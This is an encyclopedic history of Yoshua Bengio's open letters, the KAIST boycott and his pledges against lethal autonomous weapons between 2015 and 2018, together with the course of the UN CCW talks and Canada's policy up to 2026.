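# Yoshua Bengio's pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, 2015–2018

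## What autonomous weapons are, and the 2015 open letter

In 2015, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, was a professor at the Université de Montréal and head of Mila, the machine-learning institute he had founded there. He was a pioneer of deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Most of today's AI is based on this technique.

Between 2015 and 2018, Bengio signed several public documents against weapons that choose and attack their targets without human intervention. The three central ones are an open letter from AI and robotics researchers in July 2015, a letter from company founders to a United Nations weapons convention in August 2017, and the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge of 2018. In the two letters, the signatories ask governments to act, and only the 2018 pledge binds the people who signed it.

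### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and engages (attacks) targets without human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet pre-defined criteria and kills them. A person sets the criteria beforehand, but no one reviews each target before the quadcopter fires. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however sophisticated, because its operators make every targeting decision, and the letter excludes cruise missiles for the same reason.

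Many real systems fall between the two. In GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the letter's main authors, described a kind of weapon that needs a person's approval before it kills in one mode but does the killing "by itself" once someone flips a switch. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, from August 2015, adds the Phalanx, a naval gun that crews can set to fire at incoming missiles without further orders, and a drone that loiters over an area and dives into the first radar emitter it detects. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped start the letter, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that even "fire and forget" missiles sound a lot like autonomy. He said the organisers had deliberately left the boundary loose to give diplomats room to bargain.

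An autonomous weapon lacks meaningful human control, a phrase that the British non-profit Article 36 coined. It means that a person must really decide on the use of lethal force, and the word "meaningful" excludes token involvement. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but has no meaningful control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) reduced the case to two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not count as control.

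Beyond that core, people disagree about what "meaningful human control" means. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) applies the phrase to control over selecting and engaging targets, including when, where and how an armed force uses a weapon, against whom, and with what effects. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, conceded that different actors used the phrase differently. Heather Roff, a political scientist, told Popular Science, "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?" Governments have never agreed on one definition. The vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, because campaigners and some states could adopt it without settling their differences, but it would be a flaw in the operative clause of a treaty.

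### Where the letter was aimed

Any such treaty would most naturally come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN agreement that restricts particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017 (Bruun, *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*). The members decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Russia did so as recently as November 2026, when it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a conference's final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

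By the summer of 2015, diplomats had held only two informal meetings in the UN talks. Russell and Roff had addressed the second, in April. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) records that the members were due to decide on 13 November whether to continue the talks. Walsh said the letter was meant to "help move the UN talks along".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted the letter and checked the signatures. FLI is a non-profit that began work in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. On 1 July 2015, four weeks before the letter came out, it also approved a $104,000 grant for Roff and Article 36 to define the term "meaningful human control". The money came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk.

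### The argument of the letter

Russell and Walsh announced the letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The letter is a few paragraphs long, and most of it is a forecast.

The signatories predicted that armies could deploy autonomous weapons, in practice if not in law, "within years, not decades". They also repeated a description of these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. They were right about the timing. In 2022 Russell wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that such weapons existed and were in use in some conflicts at the time.

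The signatories note that replacing soldiers with machines spares the owner's troops and therefore makes it easier to go to war, but they do not try to weigh the two effects. They argue that it matters more whether anyone starts a global arms race in AI. If one major military power pushes ahead, they write, a race is "virtually inevitable", and autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

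The signatories expect an arms race to make autonomous weapons as common as Kalashnikovs because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or hard-to-obtain materials. Every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and the signatories expect some to eventually reach the black market. The buyers there would include terrorists, dictators who want tighter control of their population, and warlords planning ethnic cleansing. The signatories think the weapons are ideal for these buyers because a machine that searches for people who meet set criteria is suited to assassination and the selective killing of one ethnic group.

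The letter then argues that AI researchers should take the same attitude to AI weapons as most chemists and biologists, who have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons and broadly supported the agreements that prohibit them. Most physicists likewise backed the treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. The letter also gives AI researchers a selfish reason, which is that colleagues who build weapons could "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that deprives society of AI's benefits. *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, an article in The Conversation, called this bad history, since Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park had served military ends from the start. The historical objection is fair, but it doesn't address the letter's prediction about how the public would react to AI weapons.

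The same critic listed what the signatories had left out. The letter does not address whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier, whether it can judge if an attack is worth the innocent lives it will take, or who answers for its mistakes. It also does not claim that machines should not decide to kill people. The law professor Ian Kerr read the letter more generously. In *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice*, he argued that by calling an arms race a bad idea, the signatories had quietly moved the question from efficacy to morality. The text only modestly supports this reading. Nearly every sentence concerns consequences, and a reader who thought the arms race could be avoided by other means would find little else in the letter to justify a ban.

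### What the request leaves permitted

The letter ends with a call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is much narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a "comprehensive, pre-emptive prohibition" on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, as The Cipher Brief's *Killer Robots Drive Concern* notes.

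The word "offensive" excludes defensive systems from the proposed ban, even those that fire with no human decision. Walsh confirmed in The Conversation on the day of the launch that conventional forces could keep using any defensive technologies they liked. The critic who disliked the chemistry comparison suspected that the exemption was political, because NATO, Israel, Japan, South Korea and others had spent billions on systems such as Patriot and Phalanx and would never vote to outlaw them. Russell said instead that nobody was discussing a ban on smart anti-missile missiles because "they don't kill anyone".

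Popular Science described a hypothetical swarm of small drones built only to destroy other drones, a purpose that seems clearly defensive. In this scenario, the swarm finds enemy drones above a crowd of civilians, reacts faster than any operator could, and blows itself up there. People could argue afterwards about whether the weapon was offensive.

The word "beyond" exempts any weapon over which a person keeps meaningful control, no matter how much AI it contains. Software may find and identify the target and recommend an attack, provided a person actually makes the decision. Walsh recommended AI of this kind, arguing that better identification could help prevent disasters like the one in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a threat and shot it down. But without an agreed meaning for "control", each government can define it to suit its own weapons.

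A signature on the 2015 letter is evidence of an opinion about policy. It did not restrict the signatories' own work, and they could take defence contracts without breaking it. Russell told Communications of the ACM that it could "theoretically" be consistent to argue for a treaty against AI weapons while working on them, for instance to defend one's country against an unprovoked AI attack by a larger enemy.

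### Signatures and dates

Tegmark (2015) counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*, FLI's announcement dated 29 July. By 15 January 2016, Stop Killer Robots put the figures at 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, so roughly one signatory in seven was a researcher. FLI's page later showed 34,378 signatures in all. Musk and Stephen Hawking got most of the headlines, but the researchers' names carried more weight because they included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and more than a dozen current and past presidents of professional associations.

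The letter dates from July 2015, although FLI's page and the separate list of signatories, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), both give its publication date as 9 February 2016. FLI's page also mentions the announcement at IJCAI 2015, and a copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) is dated 28 July 2015. The February date is most likely when FLI put up the current version of its pages.

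### Could a ban work?

Objections arrived within days. The one that started the longest argument came from Evan Ackerman, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers. In *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, Ackerman (2015) argued that no "letter, UN declaration, or even a formal ban" would stop people from building armed robots, and that the sensible course was to make them ethical. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* relays his reasoning that everybody wants delivery drones with longer endurance, bigger payloads and more autonomy, which are the same properties a weapon needs.

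Ackerman also doubted that a ban was desirable. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length, accusing the signatories of assuming that armed robots will cause more unintended deaths than armed humans. He argued that sensors can answer the questions soldiers face under rules of engagement, such as whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it at them or has fired it. He thought people would be better off letting a self-driving car drive even if it were only five per cent safer than a human, and that we might likewise be obliged to develop armed robots if they reduced casualties. He answered the objection that such weapons would make war easier to start by saying that this had been true of every weapon since the thrown rock.

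Russell, Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, replied in the same magazine with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. Walsh had already answered the feasibility objection in The Conversation. He accepted much of what Ackerman says, including that a ban would not stop the technology, because a few lines of code could turn an autonomous car into a weapon. But he argued that a ban would create enough moral stigma to deter armies and manufacturers. His precedent was the UN protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998. Hospitals use the same lasers to correct eyesight, yet no arms company sells a blinding weapon. Walsh expected terrorists to ignore a ban on autonomous weapons, but they would have to build their own because none would be for sale.

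The two sides agreed that the components would be everywhere but disagreed about whether that settled the question of a ban. The letter's strongest premise, that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, also weakens its conclusion. If the premise is true, the weapons will spread easily once armies mass-produce them, as the signatories feared, but a small group can also assemble a crude version from commercial parts whether or not armies produce them. Stigma can plausibly keep factories from making such weapons by the million, but it does much less to stop small groups from building their own. Compliance is also harder to check than with blinding lasers, which are at least recognisable, because Russell's weapon with a switch looks the same whether or not it complies. Two years later, IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* called the magazine's questions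 about a ban "largely unresolved" and again pointed to how little separates a weapon with a human in the loop from one without.

The letter's defenders were more convincing on the humanitarian argument, at least against Ackerman's version of it. Vice observed that software able to tell civilians from combatants could just as well advise a human soldier, which would provide much of the benefit while leaving the decision to the soldier.

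Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a more careful case for autonomous weapons. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, an IEEE Spectrum article that Georgia Tech (2015) dates to 5 August, he wrote that human soldiers have a "dismal record" and that robots might do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, and it feels no anger or wish for revenge. Advising a frightened soldier provides neither advantage. Arkin admitted that recognising people who were wounded or surrendering remained a profound technical problem. He was not averse to a ban, but he objected to imposing one before the research was done and thought it better to call for a moratorium.

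Other critics thought the letter dangerous. Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, called it "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. The University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* compared autonomous weapons with war, arguing that war does not benefit humanity either, but no country is wrong to prepare for it until a universal ban holds. That objection applies to Western researchers and companies who give up the work on their own, but less to the treaty the signatories had requested, which would bind their rivals as well.

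### Bengio's signature

Bengio did not take part in these exchanges, but he signed the letter. A copy of FLI's published list in Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* lists "Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal, Professor" directly below Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning. Popular Science named Bengio among the signatories in August 2015 and found his presence telling. His objection to autonomous weapons did not grow out of a general alarm about AI. In an earlier interview with the magazine, he had dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse as largely irrelevant and harmful to the field, and had worried that frightened people might target researchers.

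FLI confirmed the signature in January 2017, when it interviewed Bengio about the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from its Beneficial AI conference that month. Principle 18 holds that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". This is milder than the letter and does not mention a ban. *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017) does not quote Bengio on this principle. The interviewer writes only that he signed the open letter, "so that says it all". Bengio did not agree with all the wording of the principles, but he endorsed them as a whole because he thought researchers had an authority that they should be using.

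Most of the speakers on safety at the conference had asked how an AI might fail to do what its makers meant. Bengio thought they had paid too little attention to people who misuse a system that works. He found one talk on military uses a wake-up call. He calls the speaker only "Heather", very probably Heather Roff. He said he had not realised that the military were already using a "play of words" to disguise the role of AI in their weapons, and it "got me concerned".

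## The two letters of 2017, to the United Nations and to Canada's prime minister

Seven months after that interview, Bengio signed a second appeal against autonomous weapons, this time as the founder of a company. Toby Walsh organised the letter and released it in Melbourne on 21 August 2017, at the opening of the IJCAI conference. *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, UNSW, counts 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries. The Future of Life Institute's copy, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), has 110 signatures and is dated 20 August, which was still the date in America. By November, UNSW put the number of founders at 137.

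### Why founders, and why that Monday

The 2015 letter had already shown what thousands of researchers thought, but only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy was the first to sign the new letter. Walsh hoped that support from the AI and robotics industry would "add urgency" to the UN's discussions. The founders who signed the letter said they felt "especially responsible" for raising the alarm because they were building technology that others might repurpose for weapons.

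The press release's headline, that the world's top AI and robotics companies were urging a ban, was an overstatement. The signatories were individuals, and their signatures did not commit the organisations they had founded. Some no longer owned the firms listed beside their names. Gary Marcus had sold Geometric Intelligence to Uber, and Alain Garnier's ARISEM belonged to Thales, a French group that makes weapons. Bengio signed as "founder of Element AI & Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms". Element AI was a Montreal company he had co-founded in 2016, and the institute, now called Mila, was an academic one.

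Walsh also chose 21 August because the Group of Governmental Experts, the new body for talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), was due to meet for the first time that day. The UN cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions, and moved it to November. The founders published their letter anyway, saying they regretted the cancellation and urging governments to "double their efforts" at the November meeting.

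### What the founders asked for

According to the press release, the founders want the UN to ban autonomous weapons, but the letter does not contain the word "ban". In it, the founders ask governments to "work hard at finding means" to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid their destabilising effects. They end by imploring governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Morris (2017) noticed the difference on the day of publication and called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release, though Fortune still ran the article under the headline *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*.

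In 2015 the researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The founders' letter neither defines the weapons nor mentions human control, and someone who preferred a code of conduct to a treaty could have signed it in good conscience. The letter therefore doesn't show that Bengio supported a ban. He probably did, since he had already signed the more explicit 2015 letter and, in a statement for the press release, compared autonomous weapons with biological, chemical and nuclear ones.

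The founders also changed the argument. They kept the phrase about a third revolution in warfare but dropped the comparisons with Kalashnikovs and with chemists and biologists. Instead, they predicted armed conflict on a larger scale than ever and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They also warned that someone might hack the weapons, a danger the 2015 signatories had not raised. A commander who nominally supervises a battle has little control if it moves too fast for people to follow, so the new argument is arguably a better one for regulating defensive systems too, though the founders did not draw that conclusion. The only help they offered was technical advice from their researchers and engineers.

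Morris thought the warning of a future arms race came late, because Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems already had autonomous weapons or their precursors on sale or in development. Gariepy made a similar point in support of the letter, describing the weapons as "on the cusp of development right now".

### The UN talks from 2017 to 2026

The expert group first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. The convention's 123 members had agreed unanimously in December 2016 to hold formal talks, so the founders had welcomed the group but had not brought it about. Nineteen of the members already wanted an outright ban. Walsh credited the 2015 letter with helping to start the formal talks. This is plausible, but he had organised that letter, and the informal talks were already under way when it appeared.

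Progress after that was slow, largely because the consensus rule lets a single government delay even the discussion. In March 2022 Russia complained that restrictions on air travel put its diplomats at an unfair disadvantage. After two days of argument about procedure, the meeting could continue only informally, according to *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons* (2022), an article from the Canadian disarmament organisation Project Ploughshares.

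In 2023 the members gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group was to do so without prejudging the kind of instrument, so the elements might end up in a binding treaty or a voluntary declaration. The chair collected them in a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on.

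Martin (2026), in *Policy Brief on Canada’s Position on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that Brazil led 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the draft in September 2025, and that by March 2026 there were more than 70, over half the convention's members. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) calls the text a work in progress but already "a sufficient basis" for completing the group's task.

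Governments that had lost patience also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, which led to consultations in New York in May 2025. The votes show that few governments openly oppose any action, but the resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon, and many of the states that voted for more talks had not endorsed a ban.

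The expert group's mandate ended at the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of that year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists the seven countries that proposed negotiations beforehand: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. About 100 countries supported legally binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

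Løvold, who writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the draft as it was cut back. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority still backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the drafters had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night the majority accepted "an instrument" in place of "protocol", which left its legal force open. At about two in the morning the text still provided for negotiations and for "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither was in the text.

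The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Its Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The critics have the better case, because the members did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, and any one of them can still block a binding one. Some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare a separate process outside the convention, where a majority could write a treaty without the countries that object.

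In 2017 the founders asked governments to work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race. Nine years later, governments were still talking and had not agreed on any. Martin writes that armed forces have arguably already used systems with very little human supervision in Libya, Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. Activists at the Geneva conference said that drones that strike independently had so far been used only in select cases. The wide deployment the founders feared has not yet come, but because such weapons are already in use, their warning that "we do not have long to act" was reasonable.

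### The letter to Justin Trudeau

Bengio co-wrote his next appeal, which was much more specific. On 2 November 2017, eleven days before the expert group first met, Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) wrote to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, in *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*. Ian Kerr, the law professor who had found a moral argument in the 2015 letter, led the effort. The other authors were Geoffrey Hinton and two specialists in reinforcement learning (training software by trial, error and reward), Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. The five sent copies to the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, science and innovation.

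The authors began by thanking Trudeau for Canada's investment in AI, which they put at $125 million in their background notes. They then asked that Canada announce its support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the coming UN meeting, which would make it the 20th country to do so, and commit to working with other states on a new international agreement. They cited the 1997 landmine treaty, which a Canadian foreign minister had initiated, as proof that the country could lead.

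Weapons that remove meaningful human control, they wrote, "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". This is a different kind of claim from the 2015 forecast of an arms race, which would no longer justify a ban if governments found another way to avoid the race. The moral objection would remain even if the weapons were rare, accurate and in the hands of a democracy. Kerr made this point directly in a statement published with the letter, where he called it wrong to delegate life-or-death decisions to machines "no matter which side builds or uses them". He also rejected any justification based only on efficacy. The letter also argued from consequences. It repeated the founders' sentence about scale and speed almost word for word, and concluded from it that machines would determine who lives and who dies.

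The title is broader than the letter's requests. A ban on "the weaponization of AI" would presumably cover software that finds a target and recommends an attack to an officer, but the requests covered only systems that take away meaningful human control over choosing targets and using lethal force. They also left out the word "offensive", which had exempted defensive systems in the 2015 text. A gun that shoots down missiles might still be allowed because it does not normally kill anyone, but a sentry gun that guards a border by shooting people would not be, even if its owner called it defensive.

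Because Bengio was an author of the letter, it is better evidence of his views than either of the documents he had only signed. He was responsible for its wording, and he and Precup were the contacts for journalists with technical questions. His authorship does not show who drafted which sentence, though, and the moral line sounds much like Kerr. Bengio's own published comment was "Leading in AI also means acting responsibly about it."

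More than 200 members of the Canadian research community initially supported the letter, according to the University of Ottawa's *An Open Letter to the Prime Minister of Canada*. The same page invited all Canadians to sign, and the total later passed 650, so the larger figure is not a reliable count of AI researchers.

Walsh released a twin letter in Australia at the same time. Its 122 signatories, all researchers, asked their prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, for the same two things and drew the same moral line, but cited nuclear non-proliferation instead of landmines as the example of past leadership. Each group wanted its country to be the 20th to call for a ban. The coordination made the appeals more visible before the UN meeting, where Walsh was due to speak on 13 November at the invitation of Human Rights Watch. Because the letters were coordinated, they are not independent evidence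 of what researchers in the two countries would have written unprompted.

### What Canada did

Canada did not adopt the position the signatories had asked for. Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous* (2020) reports that until late 2019 Canada considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, reasoning that a weapon that made its own decisions was already illegal and a new ban was therefore unnecessary. Mines Action Canada, which campaigns against such weapons, summed up those years as "waffling".

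The policy appeared to change on 13 December 2019, when Trudeau told foreign minister François-Philippe Champagne to promote international work towards a ban on developing or using "fully autonomous weapons systems". The instruction was in Champagne's mandate letter, the public list of tasks that a Canadian prime minister gives each minister (Office of the Prime Minister, *Minister of Foreign Affairs Champagne Mandate Letter*, 2019). It comes close to the second request in the 2017 letter to Trudeau, but is weaker in one respect, because "fully autonomous" can exclude a weapon with a token human operator, which the phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to cover.

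There is little evidence that the 2017 letter led to this instruction. Two years and a general election lay between them, and Trudeau wrote that his priorities drew heavily on his party's election platform. Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* mentions the experts' letter when discussing the instruction, but does not say that one led to the other. Disarmament groups had also been pressing the government. The letter may have helped to make a ban respectable in Ottawa, since its authors included the scientists whose work the government was proudest of funding. Establishing more than that would require testimony from the people who wrote the platform or the instruction.

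The instruction had little visible effect. Global Affairs Canada's *Delivering on mandate letter priority* (2020) records a memorandum of 12 February 2020, prepared by officials for the minister, on how to carry it out. But Canada said nothing at a week of UN sessions that September, a silence Project Ploughshares criticized in *Canada’s efforts on responsible AI must include ban on autonomous weapons*.

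In January 2021 Trudeau sent Champagne's successor, Marc Garneau, the Office of the Prime Minister's *Minister of Foreign Affairs Supplementary Mandate Letter* (2021). It does not mention autonomous weapons, but Trudeau told Garneau that nothing in it replaced earlier commitments, so the instruction still stood. The next minister, Mélanie Joly, received a new list of tasks that December from the Office of the Prime Minister (2021). It covers cyber security, the Arctic and a possible treaty on cultural content online, but not autonomous weapons, and Trudeau did not repeat the general promise to keep earlier commitments. Project Ploughshares concluded that the government had apparently dropped the task, and that this hardly mattered because no one had ever carried it out.

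By then Canada was supporting a milder approach. In March 2022 it joined the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea in proposing principles and good practices that appeared to be voluntary. It did not join the 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, that wanted limits on certain types of weapon. Project Ploughshares suspected that Canada was following the United States, its partner in the joint air-defence command NORAD, and that the Canadian defence department wanted to keep its options open. A witness before a parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) agreed that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" but partly blamed a shortage of resources and capacity in both departments. Both explanations could be true, but such a shortage does not explain why Canada chose the weaker of two proposals.

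Canadian officials later became more active but did not endorse a treaty. At the UN in October 2025, Global Affairs Canada (2025) welcomed the expert group's progress and said that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law. A working paper that Canada (2025) submitted to the convention's members in November supports "meaningful human control where it is required to uphold those principles", referring to the legal duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep harm proportionate and take precautions. That condition differs from the position behind the 2017 letter. For Canada, human control serves the law and is necessary when the law cannot otherwise be obeyed, whereas for Kerr it would be necessary even if a machine obeyed the law perfectly.

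In July 2026, Martin, a law professor, called Canada's position "studied ambiguity". Canada had expressed support for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and contributed papers on algorithmic bias and on regulation, but it had avoided concrete support for negotiating binding rules and had set no meaningful limits at home. He argued that Canada should support the rolling text, which largely matched its stated aims. The national AI strategy of June 2026 did not settle the matter and, as Mines Action Canada noted, hardly mentions defence or weapons. Almost nine years after the letter, Canada had still not granted its second request, to work for a new treaty. It had come closest to granting the first in statements that it did not act on.

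### The Montreal Declaration

On the date of Bengio and his colleagues' letter to Trudeau, the Université de Montréal opened a two-day forum on the social responsibilities of AI developers. The forum ended with a first draft of the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, and the university published the final version on 4 December 2018 after a year of public consultation. Bengio contributed to the declaration, which sets out ten principles on subjects such as privacy, equity and democratic participation. Most of it does not concern war.

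One rule on weapons, under the declaration's principle of responsibility, requires that human beings always make the decision to kill and forbids them to transfer responsibility for that decision to an AI system. The rule draws the same moral line as the Trudeau letter, but without the forecast of an arms race or an exception for defence. It leaves open what counts as making the decision. An officer who releases a drone over a town, knowing that it will kill anyone who fits a description, could claim to have decided on every death in advance. The Trudeau letter left less room for this reading because it called for meaningful control over the choice of targets. The declaration is also voluntary, and no authority enforces it.

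## The 2018 boycott of KAIST and the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge

After earlier appeals to governments, Bengio and other researchers joined a boycott of a university, KAIST, in the spring of 2018. That summer they signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, a promise about their own conduct.

### The boycott

In February 2018, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, a major South Korean arms company. The Korea Times (2018) reported that the partners were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, which it said included armed quadcopters and unmanned submarines. A Hanwha official gave the newspaper a more modest list of four priorities: a command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system, and object tracking.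 The company hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

Navigation, tracking and command software make up a large part of what an autonomous weapon needs, and the partner company could supply the rest, although none of these four products is itself an autonomous weapon.

Toby Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project*, Stuart Russell knew of no reply. Walsh waited two weeks before proposing a boycott. Conn's *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (2018) reproduces the boycott letter and lists its 56 signatories, who came from 30 countries and included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous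 weapons lacking meaningful human control".

The signatories did not ask KAIST to close the centre or cancel its contract with Hanwha. Walsh accepted that armies had legitimate uses for AI, and told Times Higher Education (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018) that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot".

The organisers also objected to Hanwha itself, saying that it built cluster munitions and a "fully autonomous" sentry robot, the SGR-A1, and that Norway had excluded the company from its sovereign fund on ethical grounds. The term "fully autonomous" is open to dispute, since Hsu notes that armed forces typically have a person make the final decision with such guns.

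Shin responded within a day or so of the letter's release on 4 April. He said that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He also promised that the whole university would do no research on autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, although the signatories had asked this only of the new centre. The signatories called off the boycott by 9 April, the day the UN expert group began its next meeting in Geneva.

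The boycott led to a public statement but did not end the contract. Russell told Hsu that only a cancelled contract would have been a better result, and that many signatories wanted to keep monitoring KAIST's work. Bengio was satisfied for the time being and favoured using boycotts again. He thought their most important side effect was educating people, governments and organisations about the moral side of AI, so a boycott could be worthwhile "even if it does not work all the time".

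It is hard to say how much the boycott changed. If KAIST had been planning an autonomous weapon, the threat stopped the project or at least made it awkward to continue. If, as Shin said, KAIST had no such plan, the researchers obtained a clarification that a reply to Walsh's first letter could have provided. The four priorities fit Shin's account somewhat better. Either way, the university had now made a specific public commitment that critics could hold it to.

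### KAIST and Hanwha after 2018

KAIST and Hanwha Systems continued to work together. In June 2020 Hanwha Systems announced a 19-billion-won programme (about $16 million at the time) to develop teams of unmanned naval vessels. Kim's *Hanwha Systems launches USV teaming technology development* reports that South Korea's state Agency for Defense Development led the programme and KAIST took part. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Unmanned Surface Vehicle Technology'* says the aim was to carry out combat missions "at a level comparable to humans".

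By October 2024 the agency had a demonstration ready, Asia Economy reported. Ten unmanned vessels patrolled the waters off a naval academy, then fought and won a simulated battle against five crewed ships posing as intruders. The unmanned vessels planned their mission and navigated on their own for about 40 minutes.

This work is much closer to an autonomous weapon than anything on the centre's 2018 list. Whether it conflicts with Shin's promise depends on who would authorise the vessels to fire in a real battle, because a boat that plans its own route can still require an officer's order to shoot. It is also unclear whether the 2018 centre had any part in the programme, since KAIST is a large university.

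Hanwha's other projects with KAIST raise the question less sharply. In 2021 both joined a consortium to build unmanned submarines that search in a swarm, which Hanwha presented as useful for sea rescue (Woo, in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Search Autonomous Unmanned Submarine'*). In July 2023 Hanwha Aerospace opened a laboratory on the campus to develop self-driving military vehicles for rough ground, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. The boycott evidently did not weaken the university's ties with the arms industry, nor was it meant to. But Shin's statement gave outsiders no way to check where the line between acceptable and unacceptable work was drawn in each new project.

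### Hanwha's investment in Element AI

Bengio had a business connection to the conglomerate whose arms company he was criticising. In June 2017 Element AI, the Montreal company he had co-founded, raised US$102 million from investors including Hanwha Investment (McCarthy Tétrault, *Element AI raises historic US$102M Series A funding round*, 2017). Hanwha Investment and Hanwha Systems are separate businesses in the same group. That November, Hanwha's asset-management company, Hyundai Motor and SK Telecom set up a $45 million fund for start-ups, with Element AI advising on investments (Hanwha, 2017). The fund was for commercial technology, including household robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

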